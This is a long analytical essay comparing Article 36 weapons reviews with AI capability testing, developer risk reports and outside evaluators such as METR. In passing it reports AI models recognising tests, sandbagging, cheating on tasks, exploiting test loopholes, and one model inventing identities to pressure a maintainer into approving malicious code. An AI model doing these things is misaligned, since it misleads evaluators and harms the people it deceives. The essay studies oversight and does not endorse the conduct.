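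In a later chapter of *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021), Jevglevskaja concludes more firmly that there is no customary version of Article 36. It would require "extensive and virtually uniform" practice of reviewing weapons from the earliest stage of acquisition, by states that believe the law requires it, and she finds no such practice. Some experts had proposed a more modest customary duty to review a weapon only before fielding it, but she finds too little evidence for that as well.

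The Red Cross, Buchan, Goussac and Liivoja support a different argument, that the duty to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law requires states to review weapons. That duty is in the Geneva Conventions, to which the United States and Israel are both parties. The argument therefore relies on an interpretation of a promise they have already made, and does not depend on a long record of reviews to create a new one. Jevglevskaja's evidence cannot refute it directly, but is still somewhat relevant, because what states do under a treaty is a sign of what they think it requires, and most of them have no known procedure for reviewing weapons.

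The argument is persuasive for a final check before fielding. But the dispute over a customary duty matters less in practice than the space lawyers give it would suggest. By Jevglevskaja's figures, such a duty would bind the 22 states that remained outside the Protocol, while 156 parties to the Protocol had no publicly known review procedure, even though nobody disputes their duty to review weapons.

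### What governments keep secret, and why

Article 36 does not require a state to publish the findings of a review, or even to disclose that one took place. The ICRC guide cites the official commentary on the Protocol, which says that parties may ask one another about their internal procedures. The ICRC's lawyers have found no other form of mutual supervision in the treaty, and this one does not cover results. In 2016 the ICRC pressed states to share how they conduct reviews, but "not necessarily the outcomes".

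States have sound military reasons to keep reviews secret. The conditions attached to an approval describe where a weapon fails, which is useful to an enemy as well as to commanders. For example, the invented loitering munition in the previous section was approved only for clear weather because its classifier made too many mistakes in fog, and an enemy who read that finding would attack in fog.

Review files also contain manufacturers' confidential data, which is one of the reasons the United States gives for classifying the files. Some governments also worry that reviews might harm their arms exports. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, vice-president of the Russian Association of International Law, told those governments at the 2016 meeting that the ICRC post describes that reviews were in their interest too, since they build confidence.

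These reasons justify withholding test data and specific weaknesses. They are much less convincing grounds for hiding the legal standards reviewers apply or the number of reviews they conduct. The answers Boulanin and Verbruggen received in 2017 show that governments also differ in how much they hide. A dash means that the answers give no specific information.

| Country | Formal system or policy since | Access to the records |
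|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2002 | Unclassified, but only for people who need them |
| Germany | 2015 in its present form | Decided case by case |
| Netherlands | 1978 | Government employees who need them |
| New Zealand | – | Officials; the public may obtain some under the Official Information Act |
| Norway | 1994 | – |
| Sweden | 1974 | Anyone may request documents that are not classified |
| Switzerland | 2007 | – |
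| United Kingdom | 1998 | – |
| United States | 1974 | Classified; military lawyers often share reviews with one another |

Sweden has large arms manufacturers and still lets the public request documents, which suggests that blanket secrecy is partly a choice. But a request may produce little if the government has classified the important pages. In New Zealand, reviewers had kept an internal register for less than ten years, so even an official with full access could not have used it to trace older cases.

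### Sharing procedures but not findings

Governments have become more willing to explain how their reviews work. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, 14 states attended Britain's 2015 forum on weapons reviews, and selected academics and people from the arms industry joined some sessions. That September the Stockholm institute SIPRI held a seminar for six states, under a rule that lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it. In late 2018 the Red Cross invited 13 countries to a three-day seminar in Australia. The Australian series of expert meetings began in 2023.

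Such meetings can improve reviews. A state designing its own procedure might, for instance, be interested in Belgium's. The Belgian commission includes a military doctor and usually has to reach a unanimous decision. If it cannot, its advice sets out the different opinions. An outsider who knows these details can judge whether the procedure lets dissenters state their views and whether the reviewers could recognise an unusual kind of wound.

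But much of the sharing takes place among friendly states. Britain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States attended both the 2015 seminar in Stockholm and the 2024 meeting in Sydney, and the Sydney report refers to a community of "like-minded States". Neither Russia nor China attended either meeting. Goussac and Liivoja regard openness about procedure as a way to build confidence between states, but these two meetings mostly built confidence between states that already had some. Governments that fear Russian or Chinese autonomous weapons learned nothing from the meetings about how those weapons are reviewed.

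Governments sometimes share review findings with each other privately. US officials can pass on some information from a review when they export a weapon. Dutch reviewers may accept another government's assessment if that government will substantiate it, or if they have had good experience with its reviews. A bare statement that a weapon passed is therefore not always enough, even between allies.

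### What is known of outcomes

Minor reported in 2016 a lack of evidence that national reviews had ever prevented a state from adopting a problematic weapon. The Red Cross had recommended that governments consider telling others when a weapon failed its review, but Minor found no evidence that any had done so.

Later publications have given more detail about how reviewers change the use of a weapon than about weapons they have stopped. In Belgium, for example, the Royal Military Academy developed tests for weapons that fire projectiles meant to stop a person without killing. Engineers shot at substitutes for the human body and modelled the impact by computer. The Belgian commission used these studies to work out how forces could use such weapons lawfully, and it recommended guidelines that covered, among other things, the distance a user should keep. A projectile that bruises at long range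 can cause much worse injuries close up, so the guideline on distance probably protected people.

The Dutch record also suggests that reviewers sometimes depart from the ministry's wishes. Most approvals carried conditions, and in 2015 the commission reexamined one of its earlier opinions and modified it extensively. However, conditions can be trivial, and the public cannot read these to check.

Rejections are harder to trace, partly because reviewers may raise problems before they reach a decision. In the Netherlands, they warn early on if they are likely to reject a weapon, and the branch that wants it can then withdraw the request or propose a different weapon. This is sensible, but the most effective interventions may never appear as rejections.

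The fullest published studies of the review process that Jevglevskaja knew of in 2021 were by the American lawyer W. Hays Parks, on the United States, and by William Boothby, on Britain.

Suppose two defence ministries each approved forty weapons in ten years and rejected none. In one, lawyers warned the project teams about six designs, and the teams dropped two and changed four. In the other, lawyers approved whatever reached them. Both ministries could truthfully report the same totals, and an outsider who saw only those totals could not tell which ministry was careful. The careful ministry's reviews may also have had effects that its own files do not show, if engineers who expected a review never proposed an unlawful design.

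Failure is just as hard to demonstrate. If an approved weapon kills civilians, the reviewers may have missed a defect, or they may have identified the danger and set a condition that a commander ignored or never received. To tell which happened, investigators would need the finding, the conditions and the orders, and in most countries they could not get them without the government's help.

Minor's observation is therefore only weak evidence that reviews fail. It is a bigger problem for governments that reject new rules on autonomous weapons by arguing that existing law is sufficient. They rely on reviews to apply that law, so they should show that the reviews have some effect. Declassifying a few cases too old to help an enemy would considerably strengthen their argument.

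### Proposals for reform

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic worked with the campaign group Article 36 to see what weapons reviewers could learn from other regulators. They examined European Union and British rules on the less-lethal weapons police use, and on nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. In each of these areas, officials have to decide about risks to health that they only partly understand, as weapons reviewers do. Minor's paper gives the initial findings:

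- reviewers should come from several disciplines and look closely at effects on human health;
- states should consider publishing some results or procedures;
- reviews should have several phases, continue automatically after approval, and reopen when new evidence of harm appears;
- independent bodies should help to enforce compliance;
- it should be clear which politicians answer for the outcome.

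Several states already do part of this. Germany's procedure draws in experts from across the defence ministry, Belgium can reopen a case when it receives new information, and some Dutch approvals require another review after a set period. Governments are most likely to refuse the proposals that would change what outsiders can see, which are publication and independent enforcement. Publishing the reasons for a weapons decision could help an adversary defeat the weapon, a risk that medicines regulators don't face when they publish theirs. States declined to create an international body to review weapons when they negotiated the Protocol, and they have shown no sign of wanting one since.

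Independent review within a country is more realistic. In Sweden, the government appoints a delegation to review weapons. The delegation is not part of the government but reports to it each year. It can only advise, and an agency that dislikes its decision can appeal to the government. Still, because the delegation is outside the armed forces, it has less reason to please them than a lawyer in the ministry that wants the weapon does.

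A second project aims more to improve reviews than to make them visible. Damian Copeland, Goussac, Jevglevskaja, Liivoja, Lauren Sanders and Renato Wolf have been compiling *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which grew out of the Australian meetings and draws on consultations with governments, industry, campaigners and academics. In 2025 Goussac and Liivoja still described it as forthcoming. Their July 2026 essay refers readers to a book chapter but does not mention *Good Practices*, which may not have been published by then. Such guides can take a long time to produce. The Red Cross was already updating its 2006 guide in 2016, and in 2021 Jevglevskaja described the update as still in progress.

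An agreed list of good practices would give outsiders a standard to compare procedures with. A parliament could ask, for example, why its ministry does not review weapons again after a software update. But Minor's objection to voluntary standards would still apply, because a state could ignore the list without breaking any rule, and outsiders would not know if it kept its procedure secret.

Without naming weapons, governments could also publish how many they reviewed in a year, how many they approved with conditions, and how many a project team changed or withdrew after a warning. This would at least let outsiders tell the two imaginary ministries above apart. It would work better for a large arms buyer than for Sweden, which does only two or three reviews a year, so an informed reader might guess which weapon had raised concerns. Ministries could also game the figures by attaching a harmless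 condition to every approval. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could check for that by reading a sample of the files.

### Who can rely on a secret review

A secret review can still be useful to the state that conducts it. Binding findings like New Zealand's and binding conditions like the Netherlands' apply whether or not the public knows about them. A lawyer inside the ministry can read the review and object if a commander goes beyond what the reviewers allowed.

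Outsiders often learn only that a weapon passed review, so they have to judge the finding by the reputation of the government that made it. A government that knows Sweden's reviewers are strict learns something about a weapon from a Swedish approval. But if it believes a rival's lawyers approve everything, it has no reason to change its mind about a new drone when the rival announces that the drone has passed. AI developers also withhold some of their test evidence, but they commonly publish results with a new model, which gives outsiders something to dispute.

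## What capability tests can show about a model

A capability test gives stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model exploits a software flaw during a test, it can do so at least with the tools and prompts its testers used. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to elicit it, which is why Barnett and Thiergart treat test results only as a lower bound on what a model can do.

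On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's older model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. GPT-4 Turbo now exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Anyone who had relied on the first score would have underestimated the model by a factor of about 14.

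A model's success on a test also may not carry over to real-world tasks. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, it will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but that score doesn't establish how well it would perform on a company's network. The format of a test can change the result too. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a paper from March 2026, reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The gap ran in different directions for safety and for capability, so testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score.

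### The arithmetic of failed attempts

Suppose testers set a model the same kind of task *n* times and it fails every time. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the testers look for the *p* at which so many failures would happen only 5% of the time:

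(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 failures with no successes, the model could still succeed up to about 3% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive failures.

The calculation can also start from a known rate. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of seeing at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A team that made 1,000 attempts would see no sign of the ability more than a third of the time. The table gives the chance of at least one success for several rates.

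| True success rate | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |

If a model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts will probably see no successes, while an attacker who makes 1,000 will almost certainly get at least one. This matters most when a failed attempt takes little time or effort, as in a search for software flaws. A 0.5% success rate would be of little use to someone doing laboratory work, where each attempt may take weeks.

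The bound applies only to the elicitation that the testers used. Running one prompt 1,000 times shows only how the model responds to that prompt. More attempts with the original GPT-4 Turbo set-up would have measured the 5% more precisely but would not have revealed the 71%.

By the same arithmetic, weapons testers would need about 300 explosions without a dud to show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of a cluster munition's bomblets fail to explode, which was the limit in the 2008 US policy. But an army largely decides how and where it will use its munitions, so it can test them under similar conditions. A developer is less able to match its tests to real use, because the people who misuse its model will choose their own prompts and tools.

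### What a finding of safety assumes

A developer that calls a model safe because it failed the tests is relying on several assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out in *Declare and Justify*. For a model that already exists, they name three:

- the testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm;
- the model could not carry out the dangerous task if it failed the proxy task;
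- the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

A proxy test supports a finding of safety only if the harm requires the ability being tested, an assumption that is easy to overlook. For example, a model's failure to write a program that breaks into a server is reassuring if an attacker needs such a program, but not if the attacker could use the model to trick an employee into giving away a password.

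Barnett and Thiergart think developers could in principle justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. Testers only need to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, and they can give themselves advantages over attackers. For example, they can take a version that has had no training to refuse and train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. A developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or if someone steals them. The testing team may also be able to outperform an amateur but not a government's hackers.

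The assumptions are much harder to justify for a model that might cause harm by acting on its own. Such a model could use abilities that no tester had drawn out, or cause harm in a way that no human had considered. Barnett and Thiergart do not know how anyone could justify the assumptions in that case.

Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model. They look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach. Testers must anticipate the threats from future models, choose good proxies for the precursors and elicit the precursors fully. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous ability and must appear early enough for someone to act. Forecasters must track everything that improves models, including data, algorithms and computing power, and their forecasts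 must be accurate.

Anthropic's experience supports doubts about the warning period. Its first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were improving smoothly.

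Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and stop development if the justification was inadequate. They believe nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so the rule could halt much of the work on advanced models. Readers who think that goes too far can still use their list to find the weakest step in a developer's argument. Tests that fail to draw out a capability also provide some evidence even when an assumption is unproved. If several skilled teams with full access can't get a model to do something, an amateur is less likely to succeed.

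### A trial with 153 novices

Models do very well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helps novices in a real laboratory.

Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The developers' filters for dangerous biological requests were off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a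 goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial, which could raise doubts about a reassuring result, but the researchers had registered the trial in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

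Other results were less reassuring. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. On cell culture, its success rate was 69% against 55%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also more likely to reach almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

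The trial could not narrow this range because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial therefore has the same asymmetry as a test of the model alone, in that failing to find a large benefit does not show that there was none.

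The study shows that high scores on written tests are a poor guide to how much a model helps a novice. An expert can tell when a model's answer is wrong and ask a better question, but a novice often can't. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching. Some participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, though those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

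The finding does not carry over to later models. For most of the trial, participants used models from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3; GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. A newer model might give the correct DNA sequence where those models gave a wrong one. People are also gaining practice with AI, and companies can build tools that supply the right questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

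A developer could repeat the trial for each new model, but would have to either delay every release by months or release the model before the results came in.

### When a threshold gives no clear answer

Anthropic described this problem in February 2026, when it explained why it was rewriting its safety policy. It had expected to use its capability thresholds to decide when to act and to help persuade others of the danger. But some models had clearly come close to a threshold, and the company could not determine whether they had crossed it. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not developed enough "to provide dispositive answers".

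Biology was Anthropic's main example of the limits of capability tests. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

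Anthropic responded by applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This was sensible for its own models, but the company acknowledged that its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act. A company can adopt burdensome safeguards against a danger it only suspects much more easily than it can persuade a competitor to adopt them.

In the same month, the company said that ruling out that a model had reached one of its AI research thresholds now required more subjective judgment than it liked. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how subjective the process was. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, meaning it scored so high that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

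The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. METR pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, although it saw no evidence of strong pressure.

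METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied substantially on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, though METR considered Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic's survey might well have produced the same results if the conclusion had been wrong.

### A threshold met by expectation

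By November 2026 the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the company's policy defines such a doubling. To count as a doubling, models must improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate, and AI doing research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes a doubling or expects one.

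Informed people disagreed about whether the doubling had already happened. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In November, METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

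METR also separately estimated the pace in October at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That range extends well below and well above the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had "multiple plausible interpretations".

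On November 10, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is going.

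A good reason to let expectations count is that a rule based only on observed results could take effect too late. By the time a test reveals faster progress, the research that produced it is already over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards.

An outsider cannot check a forecast by rerunning the test. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. This matters less when a company uses a forecast to declare a threshold met, because that is the cautious choice. Outsiders would have much more reason to object if a company used an unpublished forecast to declare that a threshold would not be met.

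A weapons reviewer also has to make predictions, because the law requires judging a weapon by its normal or expected use. But the reviewer predicts how forces will use a particular design, and its successor will get its own review, whereas Anthropic had to predict what its models would become.

### Models that behave differently when tested

The discussion so far assumes that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere, but this assumption has become less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, and warns that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from August, concludes that models' ability to recognise tests reduces trust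 in some assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists two related limitations. The company's models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and they might have stronger hidden abilities.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and still do its best. The greater concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. More attempts do not solve this problem. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, we can use 1,000 failures to put an upper bound on its success rate in tests it recognises, but we learn little about what it would do for a real user.

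Testers can train the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it had not shown. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known kinds of software flaw, because people can supply examples. It would not work for an attack that no human has discovered, since there would be no examples to train on.

Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating on tasks. METR also questioned OpenAI about things that might make the results misleading. This is better evidence than a score alone, but it depends on the written reasoning reflecting what drives the model's behaviour. METR expected that extending the method to more capable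 models would take considerable work.

A third option is to make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes taking the openings of real conversations with earlier models, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. Auditors check the replies for problems. This method covers situations that testers would not have thought of, and should give a model fewer signs that it is in a test. It is harder to use when a model uses tools, because testers may have to reconstruct the files or websites the earlier model was using. It can also easily miss rare misuse. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to build a weapon, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

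Testing an AI model differs from testing a weapon because the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. A manufacturer may design a munition to do well in trials, but the munition cannot detect a trial, so the only deception a defence ministry has to worry about is the seller's.

### What the tests are still good for

Capability tests are still useful, because many decisions do not require proof that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An ambiguous result was enough reason to act, even without proof that the danger was real. If it was a false alarm, the safeguards mainly burdened the companies and the honest users whose requests were blocked.

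Tests used this way can still warn a developer too late. Barnett and Thiergart regard them as marking the latest point at which a developer must act, since a model may have had the ability for some time before a tester elicited it. A developer that wants an early warning has to set its threshold well below the level of ability it fears.

Tests can also rank models. METR gives models tasks that people have also completed, and measures difficulty by how long the people took. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot before its November 2026 update showed that the length of task leading models could complete had recently been doubling every four months. Such a trend can be informative even if every score is too low, provided that testers draw out each model's abilities about equally well. The ranking does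 not establish that any model is safe. If a new model scores below an older one that people wrongly considered safe, both may be dangerous.

Ranking becomes harder as models reach the top of a test. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that models are weaker at work that requires judgment, but better elicitation might improve their results.

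Capability tests provide the strongest evidence when they refute a claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI's Astra built working cyberattacks in testing, so nobody could then plausibly argue that it lacked that ability. A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence, because better elicitation may later show that it can do the task. Once a model has succeeded, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse.

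### What capability tests can and cannot establish

Capability tests can establish:

- that a model has an ability under the conditions of the test;
- a statistical limit on how often it succeeds at a given kind of task with a given set-up;
- which of two models performs better when testers elicit both equally well;
- that a developer's claim that its model lacks an ability is false;
- that a developer can no longer rule out a danger, and so has reason to take precautions.

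They cannot by themselves establish:

- that no prompt, tool or further training would bring out an ability the testers did not see;
- how much harm people would cause with the model outside the test;
- that a finding about one model holds for its successors;
- on which side of a threshold a model falls when the evidence supports both readings;
- that a model which recognises tests will behave the same way in real use;
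- how much danger people should accept in return for the model's benefits.

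## Who checks AI developers' reviews and who can refuse a release

Capability tests often support more than one conclusion, so it matters who interprets them, and that is usually the developer. Outsiders can see more of this work than of a weapons review, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies. But very few people outside a company can stop a release.

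### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff run most of its capability tests, under a safety framework the company wrote. GovAI counted 11 companies that had adopted such frameworks after Anthropic published the first. METR's February 2025 list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which covers the largest American developers but no Chinese one. Zhipu AI of Beijing, IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral promised frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit, but none of the four was among the 12 companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025. A developer without a published framework may still test its models, but outsiders cannot tell what test result would lead it to withhold one.

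Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release, under agreements with the companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that both institutes, along with METR and two other private evaluators, had tested early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the agreements as voluntary. The American institute looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, while the British institute tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

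These agreements are voluntary, so a company can stop cooperating, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to do with the British institute in September 2026. The institute had tested at least one of Anthropic's recent models, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says that during that test, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, according to a summary on Bot Mutiny's website.

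Testing just before release can also be too late. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A developer may use a model for months before selling it, and it could do damage in that time. Much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot judge from the model alone. On paper, Article 36 avoids the timing problem by requiring review to begin at the study stage.

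### What developers publish

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model that describes the model's tests and safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess the overall risk, give the company's reasons for going ahead, and cover some models that only its staff use. GovAI knew of no other leading developer that explained such decisions in a structured way. GovAI still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

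Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with staff who have regular clearance. Its policy requires an outside review of the redactions only if a model is "highly capable", which GovAI considers a very high bar, and Anthropic itself judges the report "significantly redacted". In practice the company has gone further by giving METR the full version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In a March review, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and whether the company's stated reasons justified them.

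Redactions and rewording can make a company sound more certain than it is. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version matched the company's best estimate but left out this doubt, and exceeding a factor of two would have met one of the company's thresholds. METR, which read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

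Outside criticism can also arrive too late to affect the decisions a report justifies. METR published its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report in May, and its review of the August report's section on automated research in November. By then the company had already acted on its own conclusions, though such reviews can still improve the next report.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

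Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, the same day it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On April 7 it announced the model and published a discussion of how much the model raised the risk of harmful autonomous actions. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, argues that this discussion was probably late under the new policy.

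The policy required Anthropic to publish such a discussion when it "publicly deploy[ed]" a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, but it did not define public deployment. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the model's launch partners, and Anthropic's announcement said many partners had already used it for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations also had access by April 7. The post argues that if giving the model to those organisations counted as public deployment, giving it to the launch partners must have counted too.

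A second rule required Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published the discussion 42 days after internal use began, but the 30 days started only when it made that determination, and the policy set no deadline for making it. The company had found the risk of misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is unclear whether that increase counts as significant. The post does not establish whether Anthropic broke this rule.

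One reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, which they could not. Another pointed out that Anthropic had quoted the public-deployment rule in its system card to explain why it published the discussion. A third complained that Anthropic repeatedly implies a commitment and then retreats to a narrower reading when challenged. Nobody in the exchange replied on Anthropic's behalf.

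The first reader's definition is reasonable as ordinary English, but under it the policy has no rule for a model that dozens of companies can use but the public cannot. The delay probably did little harm, and the post concedes that most of the dispute is "nitpicking". Its more serious concern is that a company that has trouble following its own checklist will do worse when the judgments are harder.

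Outsiders could have this argument only because Anthropic had published both the rule and the relevant dates. They could not have a similar argument about most weapons reviews, because they do not know when those reviews began or what was due. Still, nobody could settle the argument about Anthropic. An outside party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but it does not rule on complaints from the public.

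### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work under this arrangement. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

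The six members of the METR team use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their publications, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this information and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

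METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what outside review gives the public. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Anthropic then redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing.

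Most of the numbers that outsiders could still see came from benchmark scores. METR estimated that these had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so Anthropic's pace might have barely increased or nearly tripled. To judge where in that range the true figure lies, readers must rely heavily on METR's assessment of evidence they cannot see, which METR acknowledged was not ideal.

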